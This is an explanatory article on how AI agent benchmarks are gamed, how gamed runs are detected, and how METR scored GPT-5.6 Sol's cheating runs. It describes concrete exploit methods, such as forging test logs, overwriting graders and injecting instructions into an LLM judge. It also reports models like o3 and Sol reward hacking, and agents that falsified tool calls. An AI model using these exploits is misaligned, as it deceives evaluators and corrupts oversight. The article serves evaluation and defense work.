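Some of the flaws distorted real results. KernelBench tested agents' GPU code with random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of AI-written programs and found that KernelBench had overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points. On WebArena, loose text matching and an LLM judge that accepted empty answers overstated performance by 1.4–5.2%.

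The team also found errors in its own CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, which doesn't show that the command ran. This overstated performance by 32.5 points. Another attack requires tricking the application into contacting a specific server, but agents could pass by contacting it directly. The team noticed because agents always succeeded at this attack in trial runs. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

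Flaws can also lower scores. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. The broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the agent would gain 28 points only if it passed every one of them once repaired. The estimate is therefore probably closer to an upper limit.

An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks, because it could overwrite the tests. This figure, like BenchJack's, is the most that cheating could gain, whereas the KernelBench figure is an error in results that people had actually reported.

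### How BenchJack builds an attack

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code in this study) through three stages. The agent first identifies where the scoring happens, what the tasks are, and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then scans for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional security scanners. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, looks at the tasks where the attack failed, and tries again.

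The attack may not change the benchmark before the run starts, and it may use only information and actions that a model would have during an evaluation. But a script usually takes the model's place and sends prepared responses, and no model has decided to cheat. BenchJack also reads the grader's source code before it designs the attack, and an agent under test may never see that code.

In each of the eight classes, the benchmark's designers trusted something they shouldn't have:

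| Flaw class | What the designers wrongly trusted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | An agent to leave the grader's environment alone | On SkillsBench, the agent has full control of the container where the tests later run |
| Answers shipped with the test | An agent not to find answers within its reach | NetArena's public code repository includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | An answer to be harmless text | AgentBench's grader can run part of an answer as program code, which could alter the grader |
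| Prompt injection | Graded text not to contain instructions for the LLM judge | A WebArena answer can include a sentence telling the judge that it is correct |
| Weak string matching | A response with the right words in it to be a real answer | On some WebArena tasks, a long list of numbers passes because one of them is right |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code to handle every case | Terminal-Bench treated a run with no test results as if every test had passed |
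| Trusting untrusted output | A report of test results to be genuine | SWE-bench Verified reads results from a log that the agent's code can write to |
| Excessive permissions | An agent not to misuse powers it doesn't need | AgentBench's container for database tasks can control other containers on the same machine |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list the SWE-bench Verified attack under isolation failure in one place and under untrusted output in another. The harness restores the developers' test files but keeps other files the agent added, and one of those can change how the tests report their results.

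### How secure the ten benchmarks were

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how insecure a benchmark is, because dozens of single-task flaws can do less damage than one flaw in the harness. The count is also less certain than the ten working attacks, which BenchJack verified by running them. Wang and colleagues don't describe a human check of all 219 flaws.

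After the first attack, a second coding agent repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again. The percentages below come from the paper's task counts.

| Benchmark | Main flaws behind the first attack | Tasks passed by the first attack | Tasks passed after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Isolation, untrusted output | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Available answers, logic gaps | 99% | 99% |
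| Terminal-Bench | Isolation | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Isolation | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Untrusted output | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | Code execution | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Isolation, untrusted output | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | Code execution | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | Untrusted output | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Available answers, string matching | 100% | 6% |

Two of the first attacks seem to depart from the rules. The MLE-bench attack downloads the original competition data and uses it to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions prohibit downloading files to cheat. On WebArena, the script that replaced the agent's model also answered requests meant for the LLM judge, which a real agent couldn't do. An agent that had read the leaked answers would probably have satisfied the judge anyway. These departures make the exact percentages less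 reliable, but both benchmarks still left their answers where an agent could get them.

### Why some repairs failed

The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack usually found new ones. One repair cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half only on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena. Wang and colleagues put these four through three rounds of repair and attack. By the end, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, but AgentBench started at 33% because the first attack worked only on its database tasks.

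Most of the failed repairs left the agent and the grader in the same environment. On Terminal-Bench, the repair put random codes around the test output so that an agent couldn't insert forged results from elsewhere. But the agent still controlled the container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so the forged results would appear between the correct codes. Each such repair blocks one method of tampering but leaves others open. Wang and colleagues conclude that the grader needs its own container, as in the engineering benchmark PLE.

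The two SWE-bench variants show how much separation helps. On SWE-Bench Pro, the repair cut off the network, made the workspace read-only and moved the software that interprets test results outside the container. On SWE-bench Verified, it mostly blocked suspicious files and made log parsing stricter. After these repairs, BenchJack could pass 23% of Pro's tasks and 80% of Verified's. On Pro, it passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) but none of the 465 tasks from projects in other languages.

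MLE-bench had a different problem, which better grading code can't fix. Its tasks come from past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site, and people can still download the original data. The repair removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but agents could still recover them by matching the test questions to the public data. The makers would need to use new data or disguise the old data well enough to prevent matching.

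### Can honest agents still pass?

A low hack rate isn't enough to show that a repair worked, because a grader that rejected everything would have a hack rate of zero. Some of the repairs may well have made the benchmarks unfair to honest agents. The first OSWorld repair gives an automatic zero on any task where the grader takes the expected answer from the agent's own machine. This prevents the agent from forging the answer, but also makes those tasks impossible to pass. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair rejects every patch that touches certain configuration files, some of which a programmer might need to change to fix a bug.

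Wang and colleagues report how many tasks the attacks passed after each repair, but not how many correct solutions still passed. Running the reference solutions on the old and new versions would show whether the repairs had broken any tasks. Rerunning ordinary agents would also help. The Terminal-Bench auditors did this with 19 agents after their own repairs.

### What a failed attack proves

The same team published a blog post on eight benchmarks in April 2026, a month before the paper. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the team's attacks scored 100% or almost 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The 219 flaws and the repair results come from the paper, which covers ten benchmarks, not including GAIA.

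The reported share of OSWorld tasks open to attack rose from 73% in the April post to 100% in the paper. Anyone who took the first figure as final would have thought that more than a quarter of the tasks were safe. The 0% reported after three rounds of repair has the same weakness, since it only means that BenchJack had stopped finding attacks. The attacker and the repairer also both ran on Claude Code, so they may well have missed the same things.

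Two auditors working independently could estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures:

total flaws ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If the first auditor finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the obvious flaws. Two copies of the same model would make the estimate worse, because they would find too many of the same flaws.

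### From possible to actual cheating

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown models using these attacks in normal evaluations, and that a model might find some of them hard to build. They support their claim that the risk is real with other evidence, such as a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' histories. Buntz cites METR's finding that models gamed every run of certain AI research tasks where they could see the scoring code. Seeing the scoring code also gives BenchJack much of its advantage, so a benchmark that lets agents read it is probably at greater risk.

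Most published scores don't look like the product of a BenchJack attack. The attack on SWE-bench Verified passes all 500 tasks, so an agent that scored 60% can't have used it on every task. But the agent could still have used it on a few hard tasks, and the score alone wouldn't show that. Detecting it requires searching the submissions themselves, and such searches have found gamed runs.

### Securing a benchmark before anyone uses it

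Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should look for attacks before release instead of relying on people or models to catch cheating in the logs. Logs can reveal cheating only after it has happened, evaluators must pay for monitoring on every run, and automated detectors are unreliable. A secure harness protects every later run, including training runs, where a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that many benchmarks skip the design stages that software projects traditionally went through. The paper offers its own 30-question checklist, which includes attacking the whole evaluation before release.

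Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the two audits are good evidence for this. SWE-Lancer's makers chose tests of complete user workflows partly to prevent gaming, but left those tests where an agent could overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench with a checklist designed to catch such mistakes. They judged that agents could not reach the answers in either benchmark and found no vulnerabilities in either implementation, but BenchJack later exploited both. Wang and colleagues admit that their eight classes may not cover new kinds of evaluation either.

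But designers can prevent tampering without foreseeing every trick if they run the grader on a separate machine and treat whatever the agent submits as untrusted. This is the strongest argument for secure design, and the repair results support it. Separation doesn't stop an agent from special-casing the tested input or submitting a fix it found online, so evaluators who have ruled out tampering can concentrate on these shortcuts when they read the logs.

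## Searching public leaderboards for gamed runs

BenchJack showed ways to game a leaderboard. Finding out whether anyone has used them requires searching the runs behind the published scores, and there can be thousands. Meerkat, a search tool from 2026, groups similar runs and sends an AI agent to investigate the groups that look suspicious. Its developers report gaming in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks, including the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2. They say the harnesses for those three entries supplied answers to the model.

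### Why some gaming shows only across runs

Most automated checks give an LLM judge one trajectory at a time. This works when a single run shows all of the cheating, such as when an agent searches the project's later history and copies a patch, but it works less well when every step looks ordinary.

Comparing many runs can reveal signs of gaming that a judge would miss in a single run. For example, an agent might start by reading a file of project notes, find a remark about which setting to change, change it and pass. Many real projects have notes like that, so this run alone gives a judge little reason to object. But if the same agent's notes contain the decisive hint on forty other tasks, and other agents had no such notes on those tasks, somebody probably put the hints there. Similarly, a strong model might occasionally give a correct answer without first looking at the problem, but if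 it does this on dozens of hard tasks, it probably had access to the answers.

Grouping makes these comparisons practical, since no current judge can read a whole leaderboard's logs at once. It puts runs that may share a trick next to each other and lets the agent focus most of its effort where something looks wrong. But if a trick is used only once, in a run that otherwise resembles honest ones, that run could end up in a group that the agent never investigates.

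A separate experiment supports reading runs together. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a test set, TRACE, from 517 coding runs, of which 249 are honest. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given runs one at a time and 63% when given them in groups. Gamed runs were easier to spot in groups with a larger share of honest runs. TRACE shuffles runs into groups of up to ten, whereas Meerkat groups them by similarity, so the 18-point gain doesn't estimate Meerkat's advantage.

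Meerkat's total of 28 submissions is a minimum. A submission with one looked-up answer would count the same as one whose harness supplied answers throughout. We therefore can't use the total to infer what share of leaderboard runs were gamed or how much gaming inflated the average score.

### Who cheated, the developer or the model?

Terminal-Bench's maintainers use separate terms for the two cases. If the model exploits a loophole, they call it reward hacking. They call it cheating when the people who submit an agent alter the benchmark in its favour or give it information about specific tasks. They have named three agents so far, one of them twice:

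| Agent | What the maintainers found | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, version 1.0 of the benchmark | Changed time limits | Said it didn't know this was cheating | Resubmitted with the correct limits |
| OB-1, another case | Encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | Apologized publicly | Removed |
| Pilot | Each task's test folder, uploaded during setup | Called it an accident in adapting its own testing code | Removed and invited to resubmit |
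| ForgeCode | Solutions downloaded into the agent's instructions file | None reported | Affected runs rescored to zero |

According to Terminal-Bench (2025), OB-1 was again the highest-scoring agent after a resubmission with the correct time limits, so its lead apparently didn't come from the changed limits.

Meerkat's developers and the maintainers disagree about where ForgeCode's answers came from. The maintainers say that ForgeCode begins each run by writing an AGENTS.md file of instructions for a coding agent, and that in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. They list this under cheating, but they gave a zero only to the affected runs, which is their penalty for reward hacking.

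If ForgeCode's own code downloaded the solution, the developer is responsible. If the scaffold only told the model to gather useful background, and the model went looking for the answer, the model's behaviour is part of the problem. A complete trajectory should show whether the scaffold or the model issued the download command. Evaluators could also run the same model in a different scaffold, and a different model in ForgeCode, to see which change stops the downloads.

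A model isn't cheating when it follows an instructions file that contains the answer, so a safety evaluator shouldn't count the run as evidence that the model tends to cheat. But for someone choosing an agent, the score is no more useful than if the model had cheated.

Answers hidden in a harness can be harder to find than answers a model looks up, because a lookup usually leaves a command in the trajectory. Encrypted solutions in the harness might leave only a correct command that comes suspiciously early, so a reviewer may have to inspect the harness as well as the trajectory. The leaderboard's maintainers automatically check for altered settings but also rely on outsiders to report cheating.

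They plan to run an agent judge over every passing attempt and let developers dispute its findings. They also intend to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them. This is fair to honest developers, who can remove a leaked file in time, but a dishonest developer could keep adjusting a trick until the judge no longer detects it.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

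A public leaderboard mixes gaming by developers with gaming by models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched logs from evaluations it had run itself, so no outside developer could have slipped answers into the harness. Hamin and Edelman published the results in late 2025:

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of runs, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
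| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string, the "flag". Many of the puzzles come from past competitions, and contestants have published their solutions. CAISI confirmed four successes that relied on these published solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, it confirmed seven gamed runs. In two of them o3 looked up newer code, and in the other five o4-mini passed with code that wouldn't have fixed the bug. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, so the seven were out of 2,490 runs.

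The higher rate on CVE-Bench comes from only 15 tasks, several of which had loopholes that more than one model found. In one task, the agent was supposed to exploit a known flaw to send the server into an endless loop. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so GPT-4o passed by sending it random data until it stopped responding.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested for flag guessing on Cybench tried it, some in most of their runs, and none succeeded. Agents also edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores the originals before grading. These attempts didn't raise any scores, though they are evidence of how the models behave.

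CAISI's rates describe models from 2025 and earlier and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 on a different benchmark and attributed most of the model's successes to retrieved fixes.

### How CAISI searched

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system of three LLM reviewers. Each reviewer received the trajectory, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each returned a confidence from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating, a justification, and the relevant message numbers. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every successful case before CAISI reported it.

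CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that without that background, the reviewers struggled to tell whether the agent had succeeded and often mistook legitimate ways of finding a flag for cheating. Cursor, by contrast, hid the outcome from its auditor. Both choices are defensible, but a reviewer will have trouble recognizing an unintended solution without knowing how the task was meant to be solved.

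CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. People can discard false alarms and use them to improve the rubric, but they won't see the cases that a reviewer fails to flag. Disagreements between reviewers helped identify unclear rules.

Some of the unclear rules were in the agents' instructions. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up more details about the flaw, though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It had never told them that they had to use the flaw. The new instructions allow the download, forbid looking up exploits, and warn that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. The reviewers also raised fewer false alarms with the clearer instructions.

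CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it allows agents to access software packages and a list of approved sites, because agents had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as consulting documentation. It recommends that benchmark makers specify such settings and that evaluators publish their logs. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading logs the others had posted.

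Other evaluators can build such a system with existing tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source framework built by the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs. An evaluator writes a "scanner", a check for one kind of behaviour, runs it over a set of logs and refines it based on the results. Docent, from the research non-profit Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary language, then searches a collection of trajectories for it and groups the matches. Both tools help evaluators find runs worth reading more quickly, but evaluators still have to find out how often the underlying model is wrong.

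### How often automated readers are wrong

Precision is the share of flagged runs that were really gamed. Recall is the share of gamed runs that the detector flagged. Deshpande and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as detecting 63% of the hacks in TRACE, which sounds like recall, but their "Detection Rate" is a different measure called macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

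Macro F1 calculates this once for gamed runs and once for honest ones and takes the average. Very different detectors can have the same macro F1. Here are two invented ones, each tested on 100 gamed and 100 honest runs:

| Detector | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 63 | 37 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Cautious | 37 | 5 | 88% | 37% | 63% |

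The cautious detector would be far more useful for accusing a developer, and the even-handed one for making sure that few gamed runs get through. We can't tell from the 63% alone which one GPT-5.2 resembles. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set split as evenly as TRACE, so 45% for runs read one at a time is very poor. A detector can score that low by calling nearly every run honest.

Hacks are probably harder to spot in TRACE than in most real logs, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories under instructions to make the hacks develop gradually and take thought to notice. The honest runs are also meant to look suspicious. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%. Their agreement on whether a run was gamed was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

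The set covers 54 kinds of hack. Earlier test sets, such as EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench from 2025, concentrated on a few kinds, including altered tests. Models were worst at detecting hacks that can be recognized only by understanding what the code is for, but people detected those well too. For example, an edited test file is easier to spot than a time limit that was extended when the code was supposed to be made faster.

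Detection looks much better when the gaming is real and more blatant. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot, agents gamed five of the 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data. Auditing agents from three model families flagged every known case, and people agreed with them on a sample of clean runs.

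If each of the five tasks counts as one case, a detector with 55% recall would still catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). "Every known case" also excludes any gaming that neither people nor models noticed. The auditors later found no gaming in the finished benchmark, where agents had no access to the test data. That result is partly due to the benchmark's design rather than the auditors' skill, since most of the pilot's tricks had depended on seeing the test data or controlling the score.

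### Most flagged runs can be honest

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 runs are gamed and that the judge is right 95% of the time on both gamed and honest runs.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 200 | 190 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

The judge's recall is 95%, but only 190 of the 680 runs it flagged are gamed, so its precision is about 28%. On a test set in which half the runs are gamed, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, so precision measured on a set like TRACE doesn't apply to a leaderboard.

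Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges of this quality decided by majority vote, about 74% of the runs they flagged would actually be gamed. Using three reviewers probably helped CAISI less than that, because all three are likely to misread an ambiguous log.

False alarms lower honest agents' scores if a flag automatically turns a pass into a zero. An honest agent that passes 80% of its attempts would drop to 76% if a judge wrongly rejected 5% of the passes. This four-point drop is larger than the gap between many adjacent leaderboard entries, so Terminal-Bench's offer to hear challenges is important.

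### Correcting the total

An evaluator who only wants to know how common gaming is doesn't need to settle every case. If r is the judge's recall and f is the share of honest runs it wrongly flags, then

share gamed = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this gives (6.8% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 2%, which is the true rate. The raw flag rate of 6.8% is more than three times that.

The corrected figure is accurate only if the error rates are, and it is especially sensitive to f. If the judge actually flags 4% of honest runs, the same 6.8% flag rate implies that 3.1% of runs are gamed, but if it flags 6%, the estimate drops to 0.9%. To measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, an evaluator would need roughly 1,800 runs known to be honest. TRACE's 249 would leave a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. The honest runs should also resemble the ones under study,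 because a judge may have different error rates on coding tasks and on hacking puzzles.

When gaming is rare, it is usually better for people to read the flagged runs. In the example, they would read 680 logs instead of 10,000 and confirm 190 cases. They would then read a random sample of the 9,320 unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the judge missed. If they read 300 and found no gaming, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the unflagged runs were gamed. That would still allow for about 93 missed cases, so the total would be between 190 and about 283. CAISI checked its detections but doesn't report an estimate of how many cases it missed, which is why it calls its figures lower bounds.

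### What a log leaves out

Even a reader who makes no mistakes can judge only what is in the log, and some developers withhold a model's private reasoning or provide only a summary. Evaluators can still see the commands, which are enough to identify many kinds of gaming. If an agent downloads the published fix and pastes it into its patch, its explanation matters little. In one of CAISI's examples, o3 wrote that it would download the change from GitHub for "a lesson", but the command was better evidence than this explanation.

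A model's written reasoning matters more when its commands are ambiguous, as when it writes out a memorized answer, but the reasoning may not mention the shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes detecting such cases by measuring how much reasoning effort the model needs. This method, too, is called TRACE. It works on mathematics and coding tasks with known loopholes, and also helped uncover unknown ones.

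An agent's reasoning can also reveal a motive that its actions leave unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes, from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they hoped to make a false success look legitimate. The evidence is imperfect because the records were incomplete, METR left much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents", and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could see this happened only in small tests.

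Outside researchers often have no logs to read. SWE-bench publishes the trajectories behind its leaderboard entries, so when people learned that the project history contained answers, they could check which entries had benefited. Evaluators with private tasks can't publish all their logs without revealing the tasks. CAISI suggests that they release logs for a representative subset, or at least describe their settings and how they searched for cheating.

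## Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

After finding the gamed runs, an evaluator has to decide how to count them. Terminal-Bench scores them as zero, and METR normally does the same. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated the result under three rules. The length of task that the model could complete half the time was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the rule, and METR considered none of these numbers robust.

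### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures an agent's ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which combined RE-Bench (AI research problems), HCAST (a broader set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks) and 66 shorter tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For the remaining tasks, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times.

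METR next fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here H is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion.

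The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. These problems make any time horizon harder to interpret, but they don't explain how one set of runs produced three different ones.

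### The result for Sol

METR (2026) published the three estimates in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes about 18 months.

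METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR gives no figure for the rate and warns that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. It designed the suite to measure capability, so the rate is no substitute for a test designed to measure cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results by Sol in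 its own documentation.

### How three gamed runs move the horizon

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on two-hour tasks and passes eight honestly. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. Its success rate on the long tasks is 3 of 10 (30%) if cheating counts as failure, 3 of 7 (43%) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 6 of 10 (60%) if cheating counts as success.

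With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates, so we can find the 50% point by hand. The odds of success on the short tasks are 8 to 2, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. If cheating counts as failure, the odds on the long tasks are 3 to 7, with a logarithm of −0.847. There are three doublings between two hours and 16, so

b = (1.386 + 0.847) ÷ 3 = 0.744

doublings from two hours to the 50% point = 1.386 ÷ 0.744 = 1.86

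H = 2 × 2^1.86 ≈ 7.3 hours

The table shows the horizon under each rule. The last column adds ten runs on 128-hour tasks. The agent passes one of these without cheating and fails the other nine.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon | Horizon with 128-hour tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30% | 7.3 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Discarded | 43% | 11.2 hours | 10.6 hours |
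| Successes | 60% | 37.8 hours | 16.0 hours |

Without the 128-hour tasks, doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% makes the horizon five times as long. The higher rate flattens the curve, so task length has to double more times before the success rate falls to 50%. It also moves the 50% point past the longest task the agent attempted, so 37.8 hours is an extrapolation. When the 128-hour tasks are included, the agent's failures on them lower the far end of the curve under every rule, and the highest estimate is only twice the lowest.

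METR had few tasks that could do this for Sol. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. At six runs per task, that makes 30 runs, so a loophole in one task could affect a fifth of them.

The shortage of long tasks makes estimates imprecise even without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest problems, which left METR with too little evidence to set an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours under the standard rule is therefore not unusual for a strong model. METR had been warning since May 2026 that its suite couldn't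 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A 95% interval accounts for chance in the sample of runs and tasks, but not for uncertainty about which rule is right. So someone who sees only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would overestimate how much METR knew.

METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five. This horizon depends more on shorter tasks, so it can be more stable when cheating is concentrated in long ones. In the example with two task lengths, it is two hours under every rule because the agent didn't cheat on the short tasks. But an 80% horizon doesn't help much in deciding whether an agent can do a week's work.

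### What the agent would have done honestly

To estimate capability, we want to know how many of the gamed runs the agent would have passed if cheating had been impossible. Call that share q. In the example, the honest success rate on the long tasks is

(3 + 3q) ÷ 10

An evaluator who counts cheating as failure sets q to 0 and assumes that the agent would have failed all three gamed runs. Counting it as success sets q to 1. Discarding the runs gives 3 ÷ 7, the same result as setting q to 3 ÷ 7, so the evaluator is assuming that the agent would have passed the gamed runs at the same rate as the others.

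Discarding gamed runs can therefore bias the time horizon in either direction. It makes the horizon too long if the agent mostly cheats when it is stuck, because it would usually have failed those runs anyway, and too short if the agent takes shortcuts on tasks it could easily do. The problem gets worse if the agent cheats in all six runs of a task, because the task then disappears from the data. This happened with several of the most informative long tasks in Sol's evaluation.

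Cursor's SWE-Bench Pro results give one estimate of q, about 74% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the example, that would give a success rate of 52% and a horizon of about 18 hours (without the 128-hour tasks). But we can't apply this figure to Sol. Finding a published fix takes little effort, so an agent may do it even when it could repair the bug itself. An agent that builds an exploit to read hidden tests may be more likely to be stuck on the task.

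An evaluator who closes the loophole and reruns the tasks, as Cursor did, doesn't have to guess q. But this takes time, and METR says an ordinary evaluation already takes at least one or two weeks.

The best way to score cheating also depends on the decision the evaluation informs. A buyer who needs working software gets nothing from a run that passed the tests only by cheating, so it is reasonable to count that run as a failure. Doing so is less cautious in a safety evaluation, where underestimating a model's capability is the more dangerous mistake. A model that cheats today might do the work properly with a different prompt or more training. But counting cheating as success isn't a good solution either, because skill at exploiting a grader is different from skill at a 30-hour engineering job, even if a safety evaluator should worry about both.

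The 11.3-hour estimate isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success and inflates it. Any honest runs that METR's reviewers wrongly rejected have the opposite effect.

### From o3 to GPT-5.4

METR had described the problem a year earlier in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed at least 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found gaming in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the scaffold may have been different.

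In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, and disabled the step the grader needed to measure the program's real running time. In another task, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always reported success.

The model could often recognize that this wasn't what the user wanted. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR used to test different prompts. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. Poolside and the Harbor team had more success with instructions against looking up solutions, so the effect probably varies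 with the model and the kind of shortcut.

METR found these cases by inspecting unusually high scores on RE-Bench and by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the HCAST runs. People reviewed whatever either method flagged. To compare the methods, METR tried both on RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model. It found three gamed runs by inspecting high scores and four with the LLM monitor. Two runs were found by both methods, so there were five distinct runs. The formula for two independent auditors gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six gamed runs, though the estimate is very rough with numbers this small.

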